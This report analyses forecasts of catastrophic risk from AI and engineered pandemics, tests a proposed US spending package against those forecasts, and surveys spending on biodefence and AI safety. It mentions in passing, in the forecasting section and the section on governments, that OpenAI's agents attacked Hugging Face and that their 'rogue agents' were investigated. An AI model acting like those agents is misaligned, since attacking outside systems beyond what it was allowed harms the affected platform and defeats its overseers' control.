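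Superforecasters and specialists disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive, but that explains only part of the gap between their extinction estimates. In the follow-up survey, participants had to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate from about 0.2 to 1 percent and the specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent, which left a sixfold difference. Another dispute was whether AI could kill everyone. Doubters said the logistics would be extremely hard, millions of people live in remote places and people would fight back. The other side listed many possible methods and noted that an AI might need to succeed only once.

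The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed specifically about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, about 170 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12 percent.

Despite the superforecasters' low estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the various dangers. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in the follow-up survey's question about dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending. Hadshar suggests that they see AI as underfunded compared with other dangers. If so, they accept much of the argument that AI is neglected, even though they reject most of what is claimed about its danger.

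### Newer surveys, and what the questions ask

FRI's 2026 panel gave separate forecasts for different levels of AI capability by 2030. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The median expert's estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08 percent in the slow scenario and 1 percent in the rapid one. In the rapid scenario, the estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15 percent, and experts attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. They finished answering on 10 June, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so their estimates don't take the attack into account.

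Forecasters think much smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher's estimate doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent, so the change in the median overstates how much opinion moved. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 percent, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". Only about 10 percent of the nearly 20,000 researchers invited replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. But the survey's organisers think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

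Forecasts of when AI could replace human labor depend heavily on how the question is worded. The median answer was 2042 when respondents were asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. It was 2098 when they were asked when every occupation could be automated, though the two questions seem to describe almost the same world. Anyone who bases an estimate of the danger on when such machines arrive could therefore reach very different estimates, depending on which question came to mind.

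Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event on AI risk at Harvard where the audience answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Their median answer before the event was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure at the time. The organisers had slightly changed the question, but most of the gap probably came from who chose to attend.

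A low threshold for what counts as a catastrophe can also produce an alarming headline. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, surveyed 272 experts, who thought each of 24 risks more than 5 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes even if people took practical steps against them. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, losses of $100 billion or severe damage to privacy were enough to count as a catastrophe. These figures are therefore not comparable with Ord's.

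The 10 percent figure for AI keeps recurring, which makes it look better supported than it is. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Because his figure is for extinction within ten years, it is far more pessimistic than Ord's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models, which gave about 10 percent on average. The models learned from text that people wrote, including these very estimates, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

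### Forecasts for biology

80,000 Hours summarises the tournament's biological forecasts as ranges between the medians of the two groups:

- 1 to 3 percent for a biological event that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100
- 4 to 10 percent for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent by 2100
- 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100 for human extinction

The lowest figure in the last range seems to be for natural pathogens. Hadshar puts the superforecasters' median at about 1 in 55,000 for extinction from a natural pathogen and 1 in 10,000 for an engineered one. The two groups are still about a hundredfold apart on engineered pathogens. These estimates also received less scrutiny than those for AI. FRI's funders feared that discussing the worst engineered pathogens might spread dangerous ideas, so FRI kept those questions out of the tournament and asked them only once, in the follow-up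 survey.

A separate study looked at much smaller outbreaks. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' medians were:

| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
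| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory synthesis screening | 0.4% |

The experts therefore thought that safeguards could undo nearly all the added danger. But those safeguards included keeping the most capable models closed, so that nobody could download them and remove their protections. That would require every leading developer to cooperate.

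Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. The experts had said that this would raise their forecast to 1.5 percent. A few months later, FRI put almost the same question to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and the median was still 0.3 percent (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The two panels were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it suggests that people are poor at predicting how they will react to a development.

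The median fell to 0.2 percent once respondents learned that AI had barely helped the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. They thought the risk would be 0.7 percent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Before they saw the result of Hong's trial, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range for a forecast only about three years ahead.

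### How good the forecasts have been

When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's early results, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 percent, and specialists about 25 percent.

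The results don't support the conclusion that the specialists are also right about the danger. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people with the best records were about as worried about 2100 as everyone else. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, and that rule can't be used for an event that has never happened, because there is no trend to extend.

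Predicting what AI can do is also different from predicting its effects. Forecasters expected AI to do well on the virology test years later than it did, but they greatly overestimated how well novices would do with AI in the trial. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, expecting 40 percent of the novices with AI to complete the tasks, about eight times the share who did.

80,000 Hours calls the tournament's estimates of biological risk the best available, but warns that existing evidence of forecasting skill covers months or years, not decades. It also notes that the specialists already worked on catastrophic risks, and that others in their fields might give lower numbers. Superforecasters may instead be biased toward low numbers, because they made their reputations mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, where predicting little change is usually right.

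### The cost-benefit case at low estimates

On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, their $400 billion package justifies its cost if it lowers the risk of 5 billion deaths by at least about 0.06 percentage points over a decade. If the whole risk is smaller than that, the package isn't worth its cost even if it eliminates the risk. The calculations below are this report's own, and use Shulman and Thornley's method to test the package against other people's forecasts.

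None of these panels estimated the probability of 5 billion deaths, but it must lie between their estimates for extinction and for the loss of a tenth of humanity. For all causes, the superforecasters in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* put these at 1 and 9 percent by 2100, which is between 0.13 and 1.2 percent a decade if the risk is spread evenly. The specialists' 6 and 20 percent come to between 0.8 and 2.8 percent a decade. Both ranges are above 0.06 percent, so the important question is how much of the risk the money would have to remove.

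| Forecasters | Whole package | AI measures ($10 billion) | Pandemic measures ($300 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 3% | 0.15% | 15% |
| Tournament specialists | 2 to 8% | under 0.4% | about 30% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 5 to 48% | about 3% or less | over 100% |
| Metaculus, 2025 | – | – | about 15% |
| FRI's sceptical group on AI | – | about 10% | – |

Each percentage is the share of the danger that the measures must remove to pay for themselves, so they can't pay for themselves if the figure is over 100. Counting only Americans already alive raises every share by about a quarter. The AI column uses the tournament's extinction estimates, which makes the required share higher.

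The AI measures are worth funding under almost every forecast. Even the sceptics who put the risk at 0.12 percent by 2100 should fund them if they would remove a tenth of that risk. Rejecting them outright requires a much lower estimate, such as that of James Fodor, a critic of Ord's estimates, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2120 at 0.0005 percent. That is about 30 times too low to justify the cost of the measures, unless Fodor thinks a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people is much more likely than extinction.

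The superforecasters' total of 0.13 percent makes the case for the package as a whole look much stronger than it is, because that total covers every cause of extinction. Their separate estimates for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to only about 0.06 percent a decade, almost exactly the break-even point. They also expected most of the danger to come later, and put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2030 at just 0.01 percent. But 5 billion deaths must be more likely than extinction, probably much more likely, so the package may still be worthwhile on their estimates if it works well.

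The pandemic column rests on a rough assumption that forecasters' estimates keep falling at a steady rate for deadlier pathogens. The superforecasters' estimate seems to fall from 4 percent for an engineered pathogen that kills 1 percent of people to 0.8 percent for one that kills 10 percent. At that rate of decline, the chance of 5 billion deaths would be about 0.03 percent a decade. The Metaculus figure uses the same rate, and the specialists' figure uses their own. To justify their $300 billion cost, the measures would have to cut the risk by 0.046 percentage points, which is more than the superforecasters' entire estimate. On these numbers, a superforecaster should refuse to spend that much just to prevent the very worst engineered pandemics.

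Counting smaller pandemics can reverse that answer, because the measures would pay for themselves if they prevented one in five pandemics as costly as COVID-19. If they prevented only one in ten, the benefit would cover a little over half the cost. To justify the rest, they would also have to cut the risk of 5 billion deaths by about 0.02 percentage points, roughly three quarters of the risk implied by the superforecasters' numbers. So for someone who shares the superforecasters' view, whether the spending is worthwhile depends mainly on how well the measures would work against another COVID-19.

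Including human-caused epidemics makes the test somewhat easier to pass. Suppose, generously, that each one in FRI's forecasts would cost as much as COVID-19. The latest forecast puts their chance at 0.2 percent a year. Added to the 1 percent for pandemics of COVID-19's size, that means the measures would have to prevent about one in six instead of one in five. If the experts' forecast of 1.5 percent a year in a world with expert-level AI is right, preventing about one in 13 would be enough.

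## What is spent on preventing engineered pandemics

Shulman and Thornley propose that the US government spend about $30 billion a year on measures against pandemics. That would add less than a quarter to what the world already spends or multiply it about thirtyfold, depending on which existing spending counts.

### From $130 billion to $1 billion

The broadest estimate, from April 2024 and cited by 80,000 Hours, is that the world spends about $130 billion a year on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks, or roughly $16 per person. The Center for Global Development puts investment in pandemic preparedness far lower, at about $10 billion a year. The figures probably differ because they use different definitions, since a total that includes mitigation can include a lot of ordinary public health work. Responding to a pandemic also costs much more than preparing for one. Health assistance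 for COVID-19 came to $91.6 billion between 2020 and 2023, about $23 billion a year.

80,000 Hours puts US biodefence spending at $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026. That is a rise of nearly 60 percent, but prices rose by almost 30 percent over the same years, so the real increase was a little over 20 percent.

Estimates of the total for one country in one year can differ more than fivefold. In 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, Gregory Lewis, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. He started from a $14 billion budget for health security, which also covers nuclear and chemical threats, and counted only the categories for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, about $1.6 billion each. He left out a category for preparedness against multiple hazards, though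 he thought some of it was probably relevant.

Lewis also gives the narrowest figure, about $1 billion a year on the worst biological risks, meaning roughly those that could kill a tenth of humanity or more. He adjusted spending for quality, counting a programme only to the extent that it reduces those risks. For example (not one of his), if a $500 million disease surveillance network reduced them a fifth as much as the same money aimed at them directly, it would add $100 million to the total. Most of the billion comes from work that has other aims but also reduces these risks.

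This estimate is weak because Lewis calls the adjustment "guesstimated", and small changes in the weights change the result a lot. Applied to the $14 billion health security budget, an average weight of 7 percent gives about $1 billion, 2 percent gives $280 million and 20 percent gives $2.8 billion. The estimate also dates from 2020, before most of the money that COVID-19 brought into the field. It is good evidence that the relevant spending is much less than $130 billion, but a poor guide to the actual amount.

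| What is counted | Date | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing and mitigating outbreaks, worldwide | 2024 | $130 billion |
| US biodefence, broad count | 2026 | $27 billion |
| US biodefence, broad count | 2019 | $17 billion |
| Pandemic preparedness, worldwide | Early 2020s | $10 billion |
| US biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, narrow count | 2019 | $3 billion |
| Worst biological risks, adjusted for relevance | 2020 | $1 billion |

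### What the American money buys

80,000 Hours recommends the Council on Strategic Risks' *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (2023) as the most up-to-date analysis of American spending it has seen. The breakdown is meant to make total biodefence investment across the federal budget transparent (Regan, 2023, *Introducing CSR's new Biodefense Budget Breakdown*). Such a broad total combines programmes with very different purposes.

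Sell and Watson (2013) found $6.69 billion for civilian biodefence in the 2014 budget, spread over nine departments and agencies. Of this, 88 percent went to programmes that also served other goals, such as public health and hospital care. Only $835 million went to programmes for biodefence alone.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* reports that the US government had spent or allocated more than $36 billion for biodefense since 2001. Only 2 percent of that, or about $700 million, was for preventing other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. That share may have changed since 2007.

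More recent figures exist for the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the US health department that develops and stockpiles vaccines, drugs and equipment for emergencies. ASPR's *FY2026 Operating Plan* (2026) allots $3.2 billion to this work:

- $1.05 billion to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helps companies develop vaccines and treatments
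- $1 billion to the national stockpile
- $850 million to Project BioShield, which buys products for use against biological and other attacks
- $308 million to pandemic influenza

BARDA's share includes $10 million, or 0.3 percent of the $3.2 billion, for "Disease X", a name for a dangerous germ that nobody has yet identified. Some of the other 99.7 percent could also help against an engineered germ. Stockpiled masks work against most things that spread through the air, and a faster way of making vaccines could help with a new virus. But some of the money can't help, and Lewis points to billion-dollar efforts to develop and stockpile anthrax vaccines. Those vaccines protect against an attack like the one in 2001, but not against a germ that spreads from person to person.

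### Cuts and additions since 2025

US federal bodies working on biodefence had more than $20 billion a year and tens of thousands of staff in 2024, according to Leader's Edge (2025). Early in 2025 the Trump administration began to cut many of their programmes and eliminate others. In March the health department announced it would cut its staff from 82,000 to 62,000. In August it said it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects, worth nearly $500 million, and move the money to other kinds of vaccine. The mRNA cuts matter for engineered pathogens because scientists can redesign an mRNA vaccine for a new virus within days of learning its genetic sequence. The administration also closed the US Agency for International Development, which had paid for disease surveillance and laboratories in poorer countries.

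The totals don't clearly show any of this. The $27 billion for 2026 is well above the 2019 figure, and ASPR's money for vaccines, drugs and stockpiles rose by about 2 percent in its latest plan. A budget total counts the money Congress makes available, so the government can cancel a contract or dismiss an experienced team without lowering the total.

ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* proposes $3.3 billion for the whole agency, $355 million (about 10 percent) less than Congress provided for 2026. Congress can approve a different amount.

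Yet the same agency estimates that it needs far more. US law requires a regular assessment of what the country should spend on medical defences, and ASPR published the latest in July 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, it puts BARDA's needs at $33.2 billion over three years, against $5.3 billion if funding stays at the 2026 level. The figure for 2027 alone is $13.7 billion, more than four times what the president requested for all of ASPR. (CIDRAP's figure for BARDA in 2026, $1.8 billion, is higher than the one in the operating plan, probably because it includes Project BioShield.)

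ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) cautions that it reflects assessed need and doesn't replace the president's request. An agency tends to list more needs when it doesn't have to weigh them against other uses of the money, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

The 2026 federal budget includes at least one addition suited to the worst cases, funding to develop a Biothreat Radar Detection System. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on detecting new pathogens, believes that with the right design the system could give reliable early warning across the United States. It would serve much the same purpose as the observatory in Shulman and Thornley's package.

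### The treaty against biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, has a support unit that helps its members run meetings and exchange information. Lewis wrote in 2020 that the unit had about three full-time staff. Many countries didn't pay what they owed. The members could hold their 2017 meeting only because some states had overpaid, and they ended the 2018 meeting a day early for lack of money.

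In a well-known comparison, Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that the Biological Weapons Convention had a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. His figures were about $1.4 million a year for the convention and $2.8 million for a restaurant. The comparison is safer for 2020 than for today, since the treaty's members agreed in 2022 to pay for one more member of staff, but that was a small change. The equivalent body for chemical weapons, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, has around 500 staff and a budget of roughly 80 million euros a year.

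Money only partly explains this contrast. The chemical weapons body employs inspectors, while the biological convention has no system for checking whether countries comply. The convention's members decide unanimously, so any one country can block such a system. Checking would also be technically hard, because the equipment and skills for making a weapon are often the same as those for making a vaccine. A larger budget would let the unit do its present job properly, but wouldn't turn it into an inspectorate.

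### Private donors and international funds

Private donors spend far less than governments, but a larger share of their money is aimed at the worst cases. Lewis found in 2020 that the great majority of grants made explicitly to reduce the risk of such cases came from one organisation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. This makes the specialised part of the field vulnerable if a single donor changes its mind. It lost millions of dollars in promised biosecurity funding in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

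Other specialist donors are small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on global catastrophes, allocated about $2.5 million of its $34 million in 2025 to biosecurity and most of the rest to AI. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) records $1.67 million in grants that year to ten recipients working on nuclear, biological, AI and other risks.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could change these proportions. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society against the risks of AI. It did not set aside a share for biosecurity at the time, but even 1 percent would be $250 million, a hundred times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave.

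Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* argues that governments and traditional donors spend billions on health security but disproportionately neglect the most dangerous threats. It quotes a former senior American official: "without philanthropists funding work in this area, it's not going to get funded." That remark is too sweeping, since the government is now paying for a detection system. Founders Pledge also has an interest in the paper's conclusion because it raises money for this work, but the conclusion is consistent with Lewis's rough estimate and with the small sums for unknown pathogens in ASPR's plan.

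International funds are larger, though mostly for natural outbreaks. The Pandemic Fund helps poorer countries pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. According to Fortune's *Two years ago world leaders established a global pandemic fund* (2024), it had awarded $885 million to 47 projects by October 2024. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) reports that the fund's next round drew pledges of $1 billion towards a two-year goal of $2 billion. Of that, $667 million was an American pledge that might never arrive, and without it the fund would have a sixth of its goal.

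Poorer countries can't easily make up such losses. The World Economic Forum's *Funding gaps threaten global health security, warns OECD* (2025) reports that outside money covered nearly 80 percent of spending on prevention and response in low-income countries in 2022. This matters to rich countries too, since a pathogen that starts to spread where nobody is looking for it will have more time to reach other countries before they can respond.

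The work of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is more relevant to an unfamiliar germ. CEPI funds vaccine research and wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Its plan for 2022 to 2026 called for $3.5 billion, or about $700 million a year.

Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. No country could sign it until members had agreed on the hardest part, an annex on how countries share pathogen samples and the vaccines developed from them. The United States took no part in the final talks and has since left the organisation. The agreement mainly covers cooperation and fair access, so it doesn't guarantee any new money.

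### Spending against losses

People who argue that this spending is too low usually compare it with the cost of COVID-19. *Financing for pandemic preparedness* (Duran Fernandez, 2024) also cites the estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. That sum would pay for American biodefence at the 2026 level for nearly 600 years.

That overstates the point, because it sets the whole cost of a rare event against a single year's budget. If a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 comes once a century, the expected loss is $160 billion a year. This is still about six times the broad count of American biodefence, and fifty times ASPR's $3.2 billion. (The United States would also not save the whole $160 billion by spending more, since no budget would prevent every pandemic.)

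The National Academy of Medicine's *High Level Independent Panel calls for urgent action from G20* puts the global cost of COVID-19 at $10 trillion to $15 trillion. This is similar to the American estimate, but it counts only lost output, while the American figure also puts a dollar value on deaths and lasting illness. The panel, which advises the G20 group of large economies, expects future pandemics to cost more than $700 billion a year on average.

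In an earlier report, the panel called for at least $34 billion a year in additional public money. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated a similar funding gap of $31.1 billion, according to REPPARE's *Closing the Deal* (2026), a University of Leeds analysis. Such estimates depend heavily on the method and on which countries and activities are included, and others have ranged from $1.6 billion to $43 billion a year. The panel's figure for the entire world is only slightly higher than the $30 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley propose for the United States.

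The panel also promised governments a return of 300 to one, which isn't credible as an annual return. Three hundred times $34 billion is about $10 trillion, roughly the cost of COVID-19, so the ratio seems to assume that one year's spending would prevent an entire pandemic. The panel later estimated average annual losses at $700 billion. On that estimate, spending $34 billion a year would return about 20 to one if it prevented all the losses, and about four to one if it prevented a fifth of them. These calculations are not the panel's. Even four to one is an excellent return, and enough to justify spending more.

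### How far the neglect claim holds

Pandemic preparedness as a whole is hard to call neglected. OECD's *Smart Spending to Combat Global Health Threats* found that spending on shared defences against health threats, the largest part of which is pandemic prevention and response, doubled between 2016 and 2022. Preparedness funding grew by more than 30 percent a year from 2019 to 2022, while investment in primary health care and sanitation fell. Some of that growth was a reaction to COVID-19 and may not last. But a donor who moves money from clinics to preparedness in a poor country may save fewer lives, and outbreaks are often first noticed in clinics.

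Under the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, all else equal, an extra dollar looks 130 times as valuable if existing spending is $1 billion (Lewis's figure) as if it is $130 billion.

The right count depends on how much of the general spending would also help against an engineered germ. Trained epidemiologists, spare hospital beds and stocks of masks would help in almost any pandemic. A flu vaccine helps only against flu, and a designer could choose or alter a germ to evade existing vaccines and drugs. Surveillance falls somewhere in between, because a system that relies on sick people coming to hospitals would detect a fast-moving disease but might miss one that spreads for months or years before causing symptoms.

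The narrow count is too low to cover everything that would help, and the broad count is much too high. Lewis's estimate is the weakest number behind the claim that little money is aimed at the worst engineered pathogens, but the claim would hold even if the estimate were five times too small. The relevant spending would still be under 4 percent of the $130 billion and a sixth of what Shulman and Thornley want the United States alone to spend.

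The claim of neglect fits poorly with the rest of the case based on people alive today. The strongest economic argument for spending more on pandemics relies on preventing another COVID-19, which is already where governments spend the most. Protection against pathogens that could kill billions receives the least funding, and its benefit depends on probabilities for which forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

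## What is spent on AI safety

Annual spending on AI safety has grown roughly two hundredfold since 2017, so many of the figures people quote to show that the field is neglected are badly out of date. AI safety here means research and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The spending totals mostly exclude work on privacy, bias and lost jobs.

| Year | What the figure counts | Amount |
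|---|---|---|
| 2017 | All AI safety spending (Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate) | $9 million |
| 2020 | Spending to reduce the risk from AI (Ord's estimate) | $10 million to $50 million |
| 2022 | Grants from four of the main funds | About $120 million |
| 2025 | Grants from eight funders | $566 million |
| 2026 | Grants expected from 13 funders | $1.85 billion |

The last two figures are sums of the rows in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list of the field's grant-makers. Manifund, a website where people fund projects in public, gives no totals and warns that many of its numbers are guesses. The total for 2026 could easily be wrong by a few hundred million dollars.

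Some money appears in it twice. For example, Coefficient Giving made a $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, and BlueDot's own grants have a separate row. Other rows include work outside AI. The $100 million for Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, is the most it plans to give to all its causes, including animal welfare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row for 2025 covers everything it gave that year, but only 86 percent of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

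The bulletin also omits some spending. Coefficient's public database leaves out several of its largest grants, and Astralis, a European fund that had already given away tens of millions of dollars, has no figure for 2025. This makes growth between the two years look faster than it was. Even so, the eight funders with figures for both years expect their total spending to grow by a factor of about 2.5, from $566 million to about $1.44 billion.

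Much of the money committed in 2026 will be spent in later years. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says the organisation is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $68 million for the research group Epoch AI over three years and more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two.

### One donor and a few newcomers

Coefficient accounts for 72 percent of the total for 2025 and 54 percent for 2026. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also providing nearly half the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026.

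The total for Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on AI safety depends on what is counted. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety, up from $46 million in 2024. Adding security work and efforts to bring people into the field raises the 2025 figure to $351 million. Manifund's figure of $409 million also includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

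The figures for the next two funders are much less certain. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025. Manifund expects Longview to direct $200 million in 2026, based on a target from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. An earlier edition of the bulletin gave a figure of $350 million.

The OpenAI Foundation made no AI safety grants in 2025, and Manifund estimates that it will give $250 million in 2026. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of these grants. The programme also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people, so some of this money may not be for AI safety in the sense used here.

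### Governments and AI companies

The UK's AI Security Institute has one of the few clear public budgets. DSIT, the British science and technology department, gave it £66 million for 2025–26 and plans to give it £60 million (roughly $80 million) a year until 2030. That was more than any private funder in the bulletin except Coefficient gave in 2025. In 2026, five of those funders expect to give more than the institute receives. The institute's flat budget will also buy less each year as prices and salaries rise.

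The American and European bodies are easier to compare by staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 75 people at the British institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the British and American institutes have struggled to keep staff, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

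AI companies mostly don't disclose what they spend on safety. A 2023 estimate, now far too old to use, put the total for four of them at about $32 million a year by multiplying guesses at the size of their safety teams by twice a typical salary. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, though several readers thought the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low. As an illustration, if each person costs $1 million to $3 million a year, 90 people would cost $90 million to $270 million a year. Computing power would be extra and might cost more than the staff.

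It is also unclear which company work counts as safety. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a set of notes by a contractor who spent several weeks measuring the size of the field for the training programme MATS, describes Safe Superintelligence, the extreme case. The company, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $3 billion in two years but has published little more than a 217-word manifesto. If that $3 billion counted as safety spending, it would exceed all the grants in the bulletin for 2025 and 2026 combined. According to the same notes, xAI and DeepSeek, two major developers, "basically don't have safety teams".

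### How many people do the work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, around 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated a total of 400 for 2022.

These estimates are rough guesses from staff pages, LinkedIn and published research. One reader noticed that the new analysis had also raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the current count of technical researchers might be too low by 50 to 100 percent, which would put the actual number at 900 to 1,200. Counts can also be too high. The contractor for MATS found one investor listed in a senior position at four organisations.

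The money is growing much faster than the workforce. Grants came to about $500,000 per worker in 2025. If the workforce grows by 40 percent in 2026, its average rate since 2022, they will come to about $1.2 million. (This is a crude comparison, because companies and governments pay many of these people and some of the grants cover several years.)

### A quarter of one percent

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after their first-quarter results. The safety grants expected that year come to about $1 for every $390 of that investment.

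The ratio is poor evidence that safety work needs more money. Most of the $725 billion buys buildings and chips, many of which serve ordinary cloud customers, while safety research has mostly needed money for salaries. If chips doubled in price and the companies bought the same number, the ratio would fall by nearly half, but no one would be less safe. The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework also doesn't directly include what companies spend on data centres.

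The comparison is more useful for showing whether safety work is keeping up, because more investment produces more capable systems that need testing, and safety researchers increasingly need expensive computing too. By this measure the gap is narrowing. The four companies invested about $410 billion in 2025, or roughly $720 for every dollar of safety grants, and the ratio has nearly doubled in safety's favour in a year.

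### The case that the neglect is over

An extra dollar spent on AI safety probably achieves much less than it did a few years ago. Expected grants for 2026 are about 15 times those of the main funds in 2022. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar now does about a fifteenth as much good. Lifland's estimate of $375 per life saved would then rise to about $5,600, slightly worse than GiveWell's $4,500 for malaria nets. Lifland did not make this adjustment, which assumes that safety research has not become more productive. Coefficient's chief executive thinks it has, because better AI models make useful experiments easier.

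Private funders also expect to give nearly twice as much in 2026 as the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley set as the upper limit for AI safety and governance. But Shulman and Thornley proposed their package for the US government, and donors can't do some of the work in it, such as enforcing rules for AI companies.

Far more money may become available. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion that could go to philanthropy. If they gave away 10 percent a year, they would give $37 billion. TNW reports that Berger expects about $40 billion a year if both companies list on the stock market. These sums cover every kind of charity. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but the pledge is not legally binding.

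*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) estimates how much philanthropic money would reach AI safety. In its main scenario, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when donors can sell their shares. The field can use only $0.92 billion of that well in the first year, and cannot use the full amount until 2033. About $20 billion has to be held back or spent on building up the field.

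Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast. The estimate of how much money the field can use already looks doubtful, because it is half of what funders expect to give in 2026. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since the model starts from a stricter count, which gives $0.22 billion for 2025. The rest means that either donors are already giving more than the field can use well, or the model underestimates how fast the field can expand.

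People who distribute the money complain of a shortage of staff. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own growth. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, by the organisers of a public database of funding opportunities, says the field has too few grant-makers to spend the coming billions well. The funders in Manifund's bulletin have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, or one for every $13 million they expect to give this year.

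### Where money still seems short

Extra money can help even when good staff are scarce, because it can pay for training or persuade people to change jobs. MATS began with five fellows and now takes around 100 at a time, but still rejects more than nine in ten applicants. Many of those applicants may be unsuitable, but the low admission rate suggests that the shortage is of experienced researchers who can supervise others, and they take years to train. Higher pay can attract some of them sooner. Coefficient competes for staff with AI companies where safety researchers can earn millions of dollars a year, and it encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries.

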